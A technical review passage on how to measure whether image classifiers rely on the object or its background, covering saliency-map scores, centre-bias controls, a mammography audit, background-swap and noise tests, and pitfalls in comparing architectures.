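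The table uses the first image again, where the object has 2,000 pixels and half of the saliency. The rows differ in the assumption about the other half. In the box row, it is spread evenly over the background. In the shadow row, the shadow has 1,000 pixels and 10% of the saliency. In the remaining row, the object is taken to be 40 by 50 pixels, and a band three pixels wide around it has 20% of the saliency.

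| Counted as object | Pixels | Share of saliency | Energy lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask only | 2,000 | 50% | 2 bits |
| Box twice the size of the mask | 4,000 | 62.5% | 1.32 bits |
| Mask and shadow | 3,000 | 60% | 1.81 bits |
| Mask and border | 2,576 | 70% | 2.75 bits |

The raw share rises in every case because the counted area is larger. The energy lift can rise or fall. Here it falls for the box and the shadow, where the added pixels are much dimmer than the object, and rises for the border, where they are brighter. For shadows and borders, a good compromise is to leave the doubtful pixels out of both object and background, which gives an energy lift of 2.13 bits in the shadow example. If two models swap ranks depending on how the border is counted, their ranking reflects the choice of mask more than a difference between the models.

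### Objects in the centre

Correcting for area is not enough, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, while the LRP maps of one network scored 68.1%. Pointing at the centre scored only 27.7% on COCO, where the objects are smaller and the scenes more crowded.

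*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) repeated the test with new code. Deconvolution maps of a VGG16 network scored 67.5%, down from 75.5% in the original test and two points below the score for always choosing the image's centre. Which network scored higher also depended on the saliency method. VGG16 scored higher than ResNet-50 with plain gradients (76.3% to 72.3%) but lower with Grad-CAM (86.6% to 90.4%).

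For scores that use the whole map, the equivalent control is a fixed central blob. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) gives a pixel at distance d from the centre the value

exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where σ is a quarter of the image's width. If a square object fills the middle quarter of the image's area, about 51% of this blob lies on it. The energy lift is then about 1.65 bits, although the blob uses neither the classifier nor the photograph. A narrower blob would score higher. Its width therefore has to be stated for the share and the energy lift, whereas average precision depends only on the order of the pixels.

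*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* used such a blob as a baseline. On ImageNet, boxes drawn from the blob matched the object in 52.5% of images, compared with an average of 63.5% for CAM maps from three architectures. On bird photographs, the figures were 59.7% and 68.8%. When the researchers trained bird models with randomly chosen settings, the maps did worse than the blob in 66% of cases.

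Models themselves can also be biased towards the centre of an image. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models from the CLIP family, which are trained to match images with captions. The models were shown 418 photographs of an object on, beside or under a piece of furniture and had to choose the caption that named both the object and the furniture. All 17 models scored lower when the object was off-centre, by 17.5 to 56 percentage points. In the last layer of the CLIP models that use a class token, this token's attention was concentrated on the middle of the image, while other tokens still attended to objects near the edge.

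Position alone probably doesn't explain the size of the accuracy gap. In artificial images that kept the object's size constant, four of the models averaged 25.5% accuracy for central objects and 22.1% for objects near the edge. The evidence about attention consists mainly of example maps. Chew and colleagues also stopped the class token from attending to itself, which raised accuracy for off-centre objects by an average of 8.9 points. This supports their view that the class token loses information held by the patches, but it doesn't show that central attention causes the loss, because the change didn't alter the balance between central and outer patches.

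A model whose attention maps favor the center of the image may score high on object focus simply because the object is in the middle. Comparing the maps with a centered blob can't show which model's maps are more central, because the blob's score is the same for every model. Scoring each map against the masks of other photographs as well can show this. If a model's advantage persists with the wrong masks, it comes from where objects usually are, not from finding the object in each picture.

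### An audit of mammography maps

Jaheen applied these corrections to test whether saliency maps locate cancers less well in dense breasts. Dense tissue can hide tumours because it looks white on a mammogram, as many tumours do. The audit covers 1,345 views of breasts with cancer, from 751 patients, and radiologists outlined the lesions. Of these views, 632 show dense breasts and 713 do not.

Jaheen trained three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B3 and ConvNeXt-T) to distinguish malignant from benign lesions. Each network had five copies, trained on different groups of patients, so that the maps for each view could come from a copy that was not trained on that patient's images. The maps were made with Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion.

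A map scored a hit if its peak lay within 5 mm of the lesion. Grad-CAM peaks hit 44% of lesions in dense breasts and 58% in the others. Chance doesn't explain the difference, since a random point would hit slightly more often in dense breasts. In the table, a negative gap means that the maps were worse in dense breasts:

| Gap | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy lift, unadjusted | −0.86 bits | −0.62 bits | −1.27 bits |
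| Energy lift, adjusted for case mix | −0.15 bits | +0.10 bits | −0.56 bits |
| Hits per 100 cancers, unadjusted | −14.1 | −10.4 | −12.7 |
| Hits per 100 cancers, adjusted for case mix | −7.6 | −3.7 | −6.8 |

Case mix means the kinds of lesions and images in each group. In dense breasts, 58.7% of lesions were calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks), compared with 31.8% in other breasts. Calcifications scored 1.81 bits lower than solid lumps. Adjusting for lesion type, lesion size, breast size and several other factors removed 81% of the energy-lift gap for Grad-CAM, all of it for Integrated Gradients and 54% for occlusion. It removed 45% to 64% of the pointing-game gap.

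Only occlusion kept a statistically significant gap in the main test, and that result is not robust. The gap was −1.19 bits for EfficientNet but −0.07 for ResNet-50. Jaheen also used a statistical model that let the effect of case mix differ between the saliency methods. That model fitted the data better, and in it all three gaps were about −0.2 bits and none was significant.

The adjustment may also remove too much. Density can hide some kinds of lesion and so affect which ones radiologists find. If it does, lesion type is partly a result of density, and adjusting for lesion type hides a real effect. When the adjustment covered only breast size, view angle and a marker of the scanner or site, the Grad-CAM gap was still −0.51 bits.

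#### The controls

To find out where the unadjusted gaps came from, Jaheen repeated the scoring on networks with random weights, using Grad-CAM for all three networks and Integrated Gradients for ResNet-50. These maps showed no density gap, so the gaps depend on what the networks learned.

Another control used only the image, subtracting a heavily blurred copy of the mammogram from a lightly blurred one to leave small bright spots. This map scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts, so lesions there stand out less in the image itself. The drop was 0.42 bits larger than this for Grad-CAM, 0.18 larger for Integrated Gradients and 0.83 larger for occlusion. Only the occlusion difference was significant after correction for multiple tests, so the image alone might account for much of the drop in the other two.

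Jaheen also tested whether the networks used the lesions by filling in each one from the surrounding tissue and comparing the drop in score with the effect of filling in similar areas elsewhere. The networks relied less on lesions in dense breasts, both before and after adjustment for case mix, so the lower localisation scores may partly reflect what the networks actually use.

The audit used one collection of digitised film images, and the result still needs replication on digital mammograms. Every view contained a lesion that a radiologist had found, so the audit provides no evidence about cancers that dense tissue hid completely. Most results come from a single training run. When Jaheen trained the networks twice more and repeated the Grad-CAM analysis, the adjusted density gap varied as much between runs as between architectures, with a standard deviation of 0.19 bits in each case.

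## Measuring background reliance by changing the image

A localisation score describes only the saliency map, even after correction for area and position. To measure how much a model relies on the background, researchers change the background and run the model again.

### Four changes to a photograph

A tester can show the classifier only the background, remove the background, swap in one from another photograph of the same class, or swap in one from a different class. An invented classifier with two classes shows how the results can differ. Each input is 1 if present and 0 if absent:

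boat logit = 2 × boat + 3 × water

car logit = 2 × car + 3 × road

| Image | Boat logit | Car logit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on water | 5 | 0 | Boat |
| Water only | 3 | 0 | Boat |
| Boat on grey | 2 | 0 | Boat |
| Boat on water from another boat photograph | 5 | 0 | Boat |
| Boat on a road | 2 | 3 | Car |

Showing the background alone tests whether the surroundings are enough for the right answer, as they are here. Replacing the background with grey tests whether the object is enough. The boat on grey still gets the right answer, but the boat on a road shows that the background matters, which a tester who tried only grey might miss. Grey only removes the water's support for "boat", while a road also supports the rival class.

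The same-class swap should change nothing in this classifier, but real classifiers usually do worse after it. Cutting out a boat leaves a rough edge and perhaps a rim of the old water, and the boat loses its reflection. A boat pasted onto a road has the same defects, so a drop in accuracy on roads mixes the effect of the road with the effect of the pasting. Subtracting one accuracy from the other removes most of the second effect:

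background gap = accuracy with same-class backgrounds − accuracy with random backgrounds

The correction is imperfect because pasting may do more damage in the random swap. A rim of water left around the object from the original image hardly shows against new water but stands out against a road.

### ImageNet-9

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues introduced this comparison in *Noise or Signal* (2020). They built a dataset, ImageNet-9, by grouping ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), with 5,045 training and 450 test images per class. They then made seven altered versions of it, covering the rectangular box around the object in two and using a program to trace the object's outline in the other five.

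The table gives the results of a ResNet-50 that they trained on a larger set of unaltered photographs from the same nine classes:

| Version | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Intact | Intact | 96.3% |
| Only-BG-B | Black box | Intact | 34.0% |
| Only-BG-T | Box filled with strips of the background | Intact | 43.6% |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Intact | 55.8% |
| Only-FG | Intact | Black | 84.1% |
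| Mixed-Same | Pasted | From the same class | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | Pasted | From a random class | 75.6% |
| Mixed-Next | Pasted | From the next class in the list | 71.2% |

Guessing would give 11% accuracy. Accuracy falls by 20.7 points when the original backgrounds are replaced with random ones, and by 6.4 points when they are replaced with backgrounds from the same class. The difference, 14.3 points, is the background gap. It slightly understates the effect of a wrong background, because about one random background in nine comes from the right class.

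Xiao and colleagues also trained networks solely on the background-only versions, and these networks classified between 40% and 50% of the unaltered test photographs correctly. This shows how much information the backgrounds contain, but not how much of it an ordinary network uses when the object is visible.

The background gap was 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine classes and 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet. The ResNet-50's gap was 14.3 points with the first kind of training and 6.0 with the second, so comparisons between architectures have to use the same training data. Xiao and colleagues left the cause of the difference between the two kinds of training open after finding that training on finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points and that adding more images of the same classes hardly changed it.

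#### The worst background and the necessary one

For 87.5% of the foregrounds, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class. This figure measures the worst case found by a search, not how the classifier performs on a typical new background. Even if each background fooled the classifier on only 0.5% of foregrounds, about 87% of foregrounds would be misclassified with at least one of 400 unrelated backgrounds. Some real backgrounds fooled it much more often than that. The most misleading insect background made a network predict "insect" for 52% of the foregrounds from other classes.

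They also estimated that a network trained on the smaller dataset needed the background for about 35% of the images, counting those it classified correctly in the original but incorrectly with a random background. This count doesn't correct for the effect of pasting the object onto a new background. The network's accuracy fell from 86.0% on the originals to 73.8% with same-class backgrounds and 53.6% with random ones, so part of the 35% probably comes from the pasting.

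Training on random backgrounds nearly eliminated the gap, with the resulting network scoring 71.3% on same-class backgrounds and 71.5% on random ones. In the saliency maps Xiao and colleagues printed, this network's maps highlighted more of the object than the ordinary network's did, but they showed only two photographs and computed no localisation score. The swaps show that the two networks differ in background reliance, but two pairs of maps are too few to establish that networks that rely less on backgrounds generally have more object-focused maps.

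### More accurate models

The background-only test and the background gap can rank models in opposite orders. The table compares the least and most accurate networks that Xiao and colleagues tested with each kind of training:

| Network | Original photographs | Background only | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet, least accurate | 91.0% | 15.7% | 13.6 points |
| Trained on ImageNet, most accurate | 96.8% | 20.6% | 7.8 points |
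| Trained on nine classes, least accurate | 86.7% | 41.5% | 22.0 points |
| Trained on nine classes, most accurate | 97.6% | 45.7% | 13.0 points |

The more accurate networks were better at classifying images from the background alone, and they lost less accuracy when the background didn't match the object. The paper's abstract says that more accurate models tend to depend on backgrounds less, which fits only the second result. Both results make sense if better networks extract more information from every part of an image, including the object, so that a mismatched background is less likely to change their answer.

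The preprint *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) supports the second result with newer models. Li pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background, used half of a pool of 40 ImageNet classifiers to find the hardest assignment of backgrounds to objects, and tested the other half on new photographs. Pasting itself barely affected the results of 14 of the tested classifiers, and the average accuracy of those 14 fell from 50.3% with random assignments to 43.7% with the hardest one. The classifiers with the lowest ImageNet accuracy generally lost the most.

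The gap also depends on a model's baseline accuracy. In *OAMixer* (2022), a small vision transformer scored 63.3% with same-class backgrounds and 39.6% with random ones. A modified version scored 70.9% and 47.4%. The gap was almost the same for both models, at 23.8 and 23.6 points, but the share of correct answers lost to random backgrounds fell from 38% to 33%. Reporting both accuracies lets readers calculate this share as well as the gap.

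Adversarial training did not reduce the gap in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. The cleaner gradient maps that Shah and colleagues got from adversarially trained networks are therefore not a reliable sign that those networks rely less on the background, although the two experiments used different data.

### CLIP models

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tested 18 CLIP-type models. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a desert, a living room and a railway track. The resulting 33,000 images form part of a benchmark called COVAR. The accuracy of ViT-B/16, a widely used version of CLIP, fell by an average of 23.8 points compared with the original photographs. Some classes lost more than 50 points and others almost nothing. Across all 18 models, accuracy on the new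 backgrounds ranged from 47.9% to 65.2%.

The 23.8 points are probably an overestimate of background reliance. COVAR has no same-class swap, so nobody can tell how much the editing itself lowered accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues instructed the editing model to leave the object intact, but a model that redraws an image may still alter the object slightly.

They also used saliency maps to separate errors caused by the background from other errors. If the map for a wrong answer overlapped more with the background than with the object, they counted the error as background-driven. By this count, the background caused 15.6% of ViT-B/16's errors on the new backgrounds, and confusion between similar-looking classes caused 43.7%, which shows that a drop in accuracy can have many causes. The background figure has the same weaknesses as object-focus scores. When the researchers shrank the objects, the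 background's share of the errors rose to 33.9%, but a map is also more likely to overlap the background by chance when the object is smaller.

The map-based count can differ between models with nearly the same accuracy. Two other models in COVAR had the same training data but different patch sizes, and they correctly classified 55.7% and 55.8% of the images with new backgrounds. In the map-based count, the background accounted for 14.2% of one model's errors and 23.6% of the other's.

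*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) includes the control that COVAR lacks. It tests two versions of CLIP and a related model, SigLIP, on 23,176 images of birds pasted onto land or water. For each bird, it compares switching to the other type of background with switching to a different background of the same type. It measures how much each switch changes the model's margin, which is how far ahead the class it first predicted is.

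Changing the background from land to water, or the reverse, moved the margin more than the control swap, which replaced one land background with another or one water background with another. It moved the margin 1.67 and 1.56 times as much in the two CLIP models and 1.39 times as much in SigLIP. In SigLIP, the control swap therefore moved the margin 72% as much as changing the type. Without the control, a tester might have attributed all of the movement to the change between land and water. The type of background did matter, because moving birds away from their usual type lowered accuracy in all 12 comparisons.

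#### People in the wrong scene

In action recognition, the model's task is to name what a person is doing. Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, used videos in which a person from one action appears on the background of another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. They gave CLIP and SigLIP 2 the middle frame and a list of 400 actions:

| Model | Names the person's action | Names the background's action |
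|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 4.3% | 15.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | 4.1% | 20.0% |

These errors are better evidence of background reliance than a drop in accuracy alone. A badly pasted person could make a model fail, but there is no obvious reason it would make the model name the background's action. Random guessing among 400 actions would pick that action only 0.25% of the time, whereas CLIP answered "presenting weather forecast" 89% of the time when the background came from a weather forecast.

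Most answers named neither action (about 81% for CLIP and 76% for SigLIP 2). A single frame may not be enough to identify many actions, and the pasting may have made it harder. The backgrounds also contain more than scenery. Some of the highest error rates were for "cutting pineapple" and "cleaning toilet", where an object belonging to the action may remain in the picture after the person is removed.

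When the models had to choose from five actions, including the person's and the background's, CLIP picked the background's 53.7% of the time. InternVL3, a model that combines video with language, picked it 48.8% of the time with 8 billion parameters and 48.4% with 78 billion. The larger version relied on the background about as often as the smaller one, but it made fewer other errors and so picked the person's action more often (45.7% against 40.3%).

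### Diffusion classifiers

A diffusion classifier uses an image generator to choose between class names. It adds noise to the photograph, predicts that noise once for each class name, and picks the name with the smallest prediction error. The error covers the whole image, so a large background can outweigh a small object.

Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, compared one built on Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The two process text with the same component, so the comparison is mainly about how they score images. Each condition had 525 images from 20 classes:

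| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Generated from the class name | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Generated from a caption | 85.0% | 94.5% |
| Altered colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Altered texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| None | 81.3% | 97.1% |

The diffusion classifier lost 15 points with altered colours and 19 with altered textures. OpenCLIP lost 5.5 and 7.4 points, not the roughly 2 given in the paper's text, but the difference between the two models is still large.

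OpenCLIP's results resemble those of the invented boat classifier. Removing the background lowered its accuracy by only 0.4 points, so it rarely needed the background, but altering the texture lowered accuracy much more. Testing only removal would have missed this weakness. Part of the loss may come from the editing itself, because no condition swaps in another suitable background with similar editing traces. The first generated background also isn't neutral, because an image generator given the class name is likely to produce a typical setting. This may be why accuracy was higher than on the original photographs.

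Fathi and colleagues repeated part of the test with Stable Diffusion 3. Its accuracy fell from 42.1% to 26.7% with altered textures. It lost fewer percentage points than Stable Diffusion 2 (15 against 19) but a larger share of its correct answers (37% against 21%). Which model appears to rely more on the background can therefore depend on which of these measures is used.

### Traces of the editing

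Li measured how much pasting alone disturbs a classifier by cutting out each object and pasting it back onto its own surroundings. Li excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers among 800 images changed by more than eight. Of the 20 classifiers, 18 passed on one set of photographs but only 14 on another, so pasting can disturb some models even when the background stays the same. A classifier could also pass by gaining as many correct answers as it lost. Blurring the edge of the paste or trimming it by a pixel left the drop in accuracy on the hardest backgrounds between 6.2 and 6.8 points, so the edge doesn't seem to explain the drop.

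Plain grey was an easy background for the classifiers that chose the hardest assignment. They did worse than on grey in 58 of the 64 combinations of object and background, and slightly worse even for aeroplanes against sky or clouds. By contrast, the nine-class ResNet-50 of Xiao and colleagues did better with a suitable background than with a black one (89.9% against 84.1%). An empty background removes both helpful context and distracting detail, and the balance between the two may vary from one model to another.

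Covering the object has a different problem, because the cover can give information about the object. The nine-class ResNet-50 scored 55.8% when the objects were replaced with black silhouettes and 34.0% when they were replaced with black boxes. The outline probably accounts for much of this difference, although a silhouette also leaves more of the background visible. A box can also give information about the object. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds scored about 23% on background-only images, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the excess over chance (11%) to the size of the box.

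A tester can instead fill the hole left by the object with generated scenery. Xiao and colleagues chose not to use a trained model for this because it might learn to fill a gap in a flower with an insect. *Corner Cases* (2025) uses one, after widening the masks to avoid traces of the object at the edges, and reports that the filled backgrounds still contain cues to the label. A score on "background only" images can therefore partly reflect information from the object.

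Blocking the background inside the network avoids visibly covering part of the image, but the result depends on which layer is changed. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran a classifier on a photograph and on a copy without a chosen cue, such as the usual background. They then replaced the network's values at the cue's location with those from the copy, one layer at a time. This largely reversed the cue's effect in early layers but had little effect in later ones, because the information had spread to other locations. If a replacement in a late layer changes nothing, that is therefore not evidence that the classifier ignored the background.

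### Cues that replace each other

The classifier that takes the larger of the boat and water signals would have a background gap near zero on photographs of clear, large boats, but it would also answer "boat" for an empty sea. Testers can detect this reliance on water by also showing the background alone, or by blurring or otherwise weakening the object before they swap the background. The second test is closer to practice because real boats are often small, distant or half hidden.

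In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, CLIP recognised a large elephant on a railway track but answered "freight car" when they shrank the elephant. This shows why a test with large, clear objects may underestimate reliance on the background, though one example can't show how often such errors happen.

### When using the background is correct

None of these tests can show whether background reliance is a fault. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) swaps backgrounds during training to reduce reliance on them, and assumes that the foreground alone determines the label. This assumption is reasonable for boats, since a boat in dry dock is still a boat, but less so for actions. A person making swimming motions may be swimming or only miming, and water in the background helps distinguish the two.

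Removing the context can lower accuracy. Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky trained a video classifier on people cut out from their surroundings. On videos with swapped backgrounds, it predicted the background's action 2.1% of the time, compared with 23.4% for the ordinary classifier. On ordinary videos, with the people again cut out, its accuracy was 23.5%, compared with 49.9% for the ordinary classifier on intact videos. Combining the intact video with the cut-out person worked better, with one such version reaching 52.0% accuracy on ordinary videos and predicting the background's action 19.6% of the time when backgrounds were swapped.

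The network that Xiao and colleagues trained on random backgrounds was also less accurate on unaltered photographs. It classified 73.2% of them correctly, against 86.0% for the ordinary network, though its training images also had defects from pasting. Which network is better depends on the images it will be used on. The ordinary network makes about half as many errors on photographs like those in the training set, but its accuracy on images with random backgrounds is 18 points lower than the other network's.

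## Comparing models by their object focus

Swapping backgrounds requires object masks, image editing and a control for the editing. Comparing saliency maps is easier, and it can reveal differences that test accuracy hides. Bach and colleagues demonstrated this in 2015 with two classifiers for the PASCAL VOC photographs. (Sebastian Bach now publishes as Sebastian Lapuschkin, and his SpRAy method later sorted the horse maps of the same older type of classifier.)

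One of the two was a convolutional network. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that describes many small patches of a photograph, compares them with a learned set of typical patches, averages the results over the whole image and passes them to a linear classifier. The table gives each classifier's average precision, which measures how well it ranks photographs that contain the class above those that don't, and where LRP placed most of the positive evidence:

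| Class | Fisher vectors | Deep network | Fisher vector maps | Deep network maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 70.9% | 77.2% | Water below the boat | Boat |
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% | Copyright tag in the corner | Horse |
| Sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% | Wool, and some grass | Outline of the sheep |

The horse scores are about one point apart, so nobody would suspect from them that one classifier relied on a copyright tag. The pattern also appeared in maps averaged over a sample of each class, where the Fisher vector maps were bright at the bottom for boats and in the bottom left corner for horses.

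Bach and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The Fisher vector map changed completely, while the deep network's map hardly changed. They wrote that the Fisher vector classifier would do considerably worse without the tag and on boats out of the water, but they published no scores for either case, so the check only compares maps. It would have been stronger if they had reported the horse score before and after removing the tag from many photographs, and had pasted the tag onto pictures of other animals.

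Across all 20 classes, the Fisher vector classifier generally had higher outside-inside ratios than the deep network, especially for boats, aeroplanes and indoor objects such as chairs and sofas. The deep network's ratio for aeroplanes was one of its lowest. The Fisher vector classifier's ratios were low for cars, bicycles and motorbikes, which all appear on streets, so a street background doesn't help distinguish them.

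The two sets of maps are not fully comparable. The Fisher vector classifier was trained on the 2007 edition of the dataset, while the deep network was trained on ImageNet and then on the 2012 edition, where the tag may have been more or less common. Bach and colleagues also used different LRP rules for the two, and spread the relevance of each Fisher vector patch evenly over its pixels. This spreading would blur the maps and raise the ratio, but it wouldn't move the evidence from a boat to the water below it. So the examples are more convincing than the exact ratios. The conclusion that deep networks ignore context is too strong, given how much accuracy later networks lost on random backgrounds.

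### Noise on the object and noise on the background

In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues ran a larger comparison and checked the saliency maps against an intervention. They built a dataset, RIVAL10, from about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, such as ship, bird and truck, and paid workers to outline the object in each one. They froze each pretrained model and trained only a new final layer to sort images into the ten classes. Every model then exceeded 90% accuracy.

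For each of about 5,000 test photographs, they added random noise to the pixels of the object only, and separately to the background only. They used seven noise levels with ten trials each. Relative foreground sensitivity, or RFS, compares the two accuracies:

RFS = (accuracy with background noise − accuracy with object noise) / (2 × the smaller of m and 1 − m)

Here m is the average of the two accuracies. The denominator is the largest gap that two accuracies with that average could have, so RFS runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means that noise on the object does more harm. Three invented models show how it behaves:

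| Model | Object noise | Background noise | Average | Largest possible gap | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Model B has half the gap of model A but a higher RFS, because two accuracies that average 0.90 can't be more than 0.20 apart. Correcting for this limit is useful for comparing models that tolerate noise to different degrees, but it also means RFS doesn't measure how much harm background noise does. Model C has the lowest RFS, although its accuracy with background noise is 14 points higher than model A's.

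Noise also differs from the background swaps in ImageNet-9 because it leaves the scenery recognisable. Suppose a classifier uses the average blue value of 10,000 water pixels. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.24 typically shifts that average by only 0.24 / √10,000 = 0.0024, so the noise test would miss a cue that a swap would reveal. The noise test could also wrongly suggest that a model uses the scenery, if the model ignores the scenery but responds to the noise as a texture.

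#### How the models ranked

ResNets with adversarial training had the lowest RFS, far below that of ordinary ResNets. SimCLR, a ResNet trained without labels to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture, had the next lowest. CLIP's training also seemed to lower RFS, in both ResNets and transformers.

Among the transformers, the ordinary ViT models had much higher RFS than DeiT, a version trained on less data with heavily altered copies of the photographs. Larger patches lowered RFS. The RFS of transformers rose with the noise level, while that of ResNets stayed about the same. Their ranking therefore depends on how much noise the tester adds, and at low noise transformers sometimes had lower RFS than ResNets.

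Adding equal noise to each pixel puts more total noise into the larger region. The supplement to *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* repeats the experiment with equal total noise in the two regions and reports nearly identical trends. It also reports the same trends among models with about 23 million parameters, so model size doesn't explain them. Training data could explain some of them, because the ViT and CLIP models were trained on larger datasets than the others.

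#### What the maps showed

The researchers made Grad-CAM maps for the same models, kept the pixels above half the maximum and computed the IoU with the object masks. The average IoU was similar across models despite the large differences in RFS. Four other localisation scores didn't separate the models consistently either. Where they did show differences, these often ran against the noise test:

| Models | RFS | Grad-CAM's agreement with the object |
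|---|---|---|
| ResNets with adversarial training | Lowest of all | High |
| DeiT | Much lower than ViT | High |
| ViT | Much higher than DeiT | Generally low |
| CLIP transformers | Lowered by CLIP's training | Consistently lower than the rest |

DeiT ranks above ViT by object focus but below it by RFS. Only the CLIP transformers look background-focused in both columns. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues conclude that saliency maps may give an incomplete picture of a model's sensitivity. This is fair, although RFS also misses some things and doesn't provide a correct answer for judging the maps. The results of another test with the same photographs partly match RFS. When the researchers turned the backgrounds grey, the adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR lost the most accuracy, and the transformers did well.

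The results differed more between classes than between models. Ships and birds were often more sensitive to background noise, according to the caption of the figure with the noise results, a later passage and the supplement. The paper's discussion of these results lists ships and cats, but "cats" is probably a slip. The photographs in which Grad-CAM favoured the background most showed water and coasts around ships, and twigs and branches around birds.

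The saliency maps and noise tests therefore agree more about classes than about models. Part of this agreement may come from object size, since a small object lowers the IoU expected by chance and leaves more background to corrupt. When the total noise was equal, the differences between classes were slightly smaller. However, saliency recall, the share of the object covered by the brightest part of the map, was higher for birds and ships, which the researchers attribute to the score's bias towards small objects.

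### Repeats with other models and photographs

*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* adapts RFS to 42 models and 226,000 images from 985 classes. The adapted version needs no new final layer, so it tests the models as their developers released them. With only ten broad classes, a model may discard details it normally uses, such as those that separate an ocean liner from a container ship, because it doesn't need them to tell a ship from a truck. Transformers and adversarially trained ResNets again scored lower than ordinary ResNets. However, the "core" regions come from the neurons of one robust model, not from outlines that people drew around whole objects.

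Hiding regions gives a less simple picture of transformers. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) blanks out either the background or the object, using ImageNet's boxes, and counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the model's five best guesses:

| Network | Whole image | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 98.4% | 93.9% | 28.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 99.6% | 96.2% | 33.7% |
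| ResNet-50 | 98.0% | 89.7% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 98.9% | 90.7% | 19.7% |

Among these four networks, the transformers use the background more than the ResNets do, but their performance drops less when it is removed. Neither finding implies the other. The boxes leave some background around the object, which may help the transformers more than the ResNets.

Model rankings may also change with the choice of photographs. *Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) provides object masks for 15 ImageNet classes with very strong background cues. Models relied on such cues far more there than in RIVAL10, where the objects are larger and closer to the centre. *Corner Cases*, an even harder test, pastes dogs and turtles onto backgrounds from classes such as canoe, gondola and volleyball, which models could still name after the original object was removed. RIVAL10's large central objects make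 it easy for very different models to get similar localisation scores.

There appears to be no published RFS measurement for DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, two widely used recent vision transformers. The RIVAL10 procedure would suit both, since it needs only a frozen model and a new final layer. Comparing maps of their tokens would be more likely to mislead. *RADIO1D* (2026) tests how well each token alone identifies the class of the whole photograph. DINOv3's tokens do better on average, but SigLIP 2 has three tokens that stand out as summaries of the whole image. DINOv3's tokens also closely resemble their neighbours. A bright spot at one position could therefore reflect local evidence in DINOv3 and a summary of the whole photograph in SigLIP 2.

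### Other reasons why maps differ

Two models can use the same evidence and still get different object-focus scores, for example because their saliency maps have different cell sizes. Suppose both models use only a boat of 48 by 48 pixels, and each map marks every cell that the boat touches, with equal values. If the first map's cells are 16 pixels wide and line up with the boat, 100% of that map lies on the boat. If the second map's cells are 32 pixels wide, the boat touches four cells that cover 64 by 64 pixels, so only 2,304 / 4,096, or 56%, of that map lies on the boat. Averaging the first map down to the coarser grid narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because 69% of the first map would still lie on the boat.

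It is hard to choose equivalent layers in different models. In a ResNet, Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer. A standard vision transformer computes its class scores from the class token alone, so the patch tokens that leave the last layer can't affect any score. Their gradients are zero and the map is blank. Users have to choose an earlier point, where the tokens have mixed information from across the image to a different degree than the cells of the ResNet.

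Making a saliency map for a transformer requires turning its tokens into a picture, and this step depends on the model's design. In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) drop the class token of a ViT and arrange the remaining tokens in a grid. Swin, another transformer, has no class token to drop, and MaxViT, which combines convolution with attention, already produces a grid.

Some methods fit only one kind of architecture. In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) trained a ViT and a ResNet-50 to match maps of where people look. The ViT's attention rollout maps moved closer to the human ones, and the model kept its accuracy on ImageNet and two harder test sets. But the correlation between the ResNet's Grad-CAM maps and the human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and the network's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%.

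Knights suggests that the ViT's separate attention mechanism makes it uniquely suited to such training. But the two experiments used different saliency methods as well as different architectures, and the saliency method was also part of the training target. In the ViT, training changed only the attention weights, which rollout displays. Grad-CAM depends on the ResNet's features and the slopes of its class scores, so changing the map is more likely to disturb the classification. The failure could come from the method, the architecture or both.

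Differences in the scale of a score can be mistaken for differences between models. In the RIVAL10 study, Grad-CAM maps were much patchier for transformers than for ResNets, whose maps usually had one or two clusters, so a fixed threshold may suit one architecture better than the other. Scores with the same name may also use different formulas. The IoU formula printed in the RIVAL10 supplement divides the overlap by the sum of the two areas instead of their union, so a perfect map would score 0.5 instead of 1.

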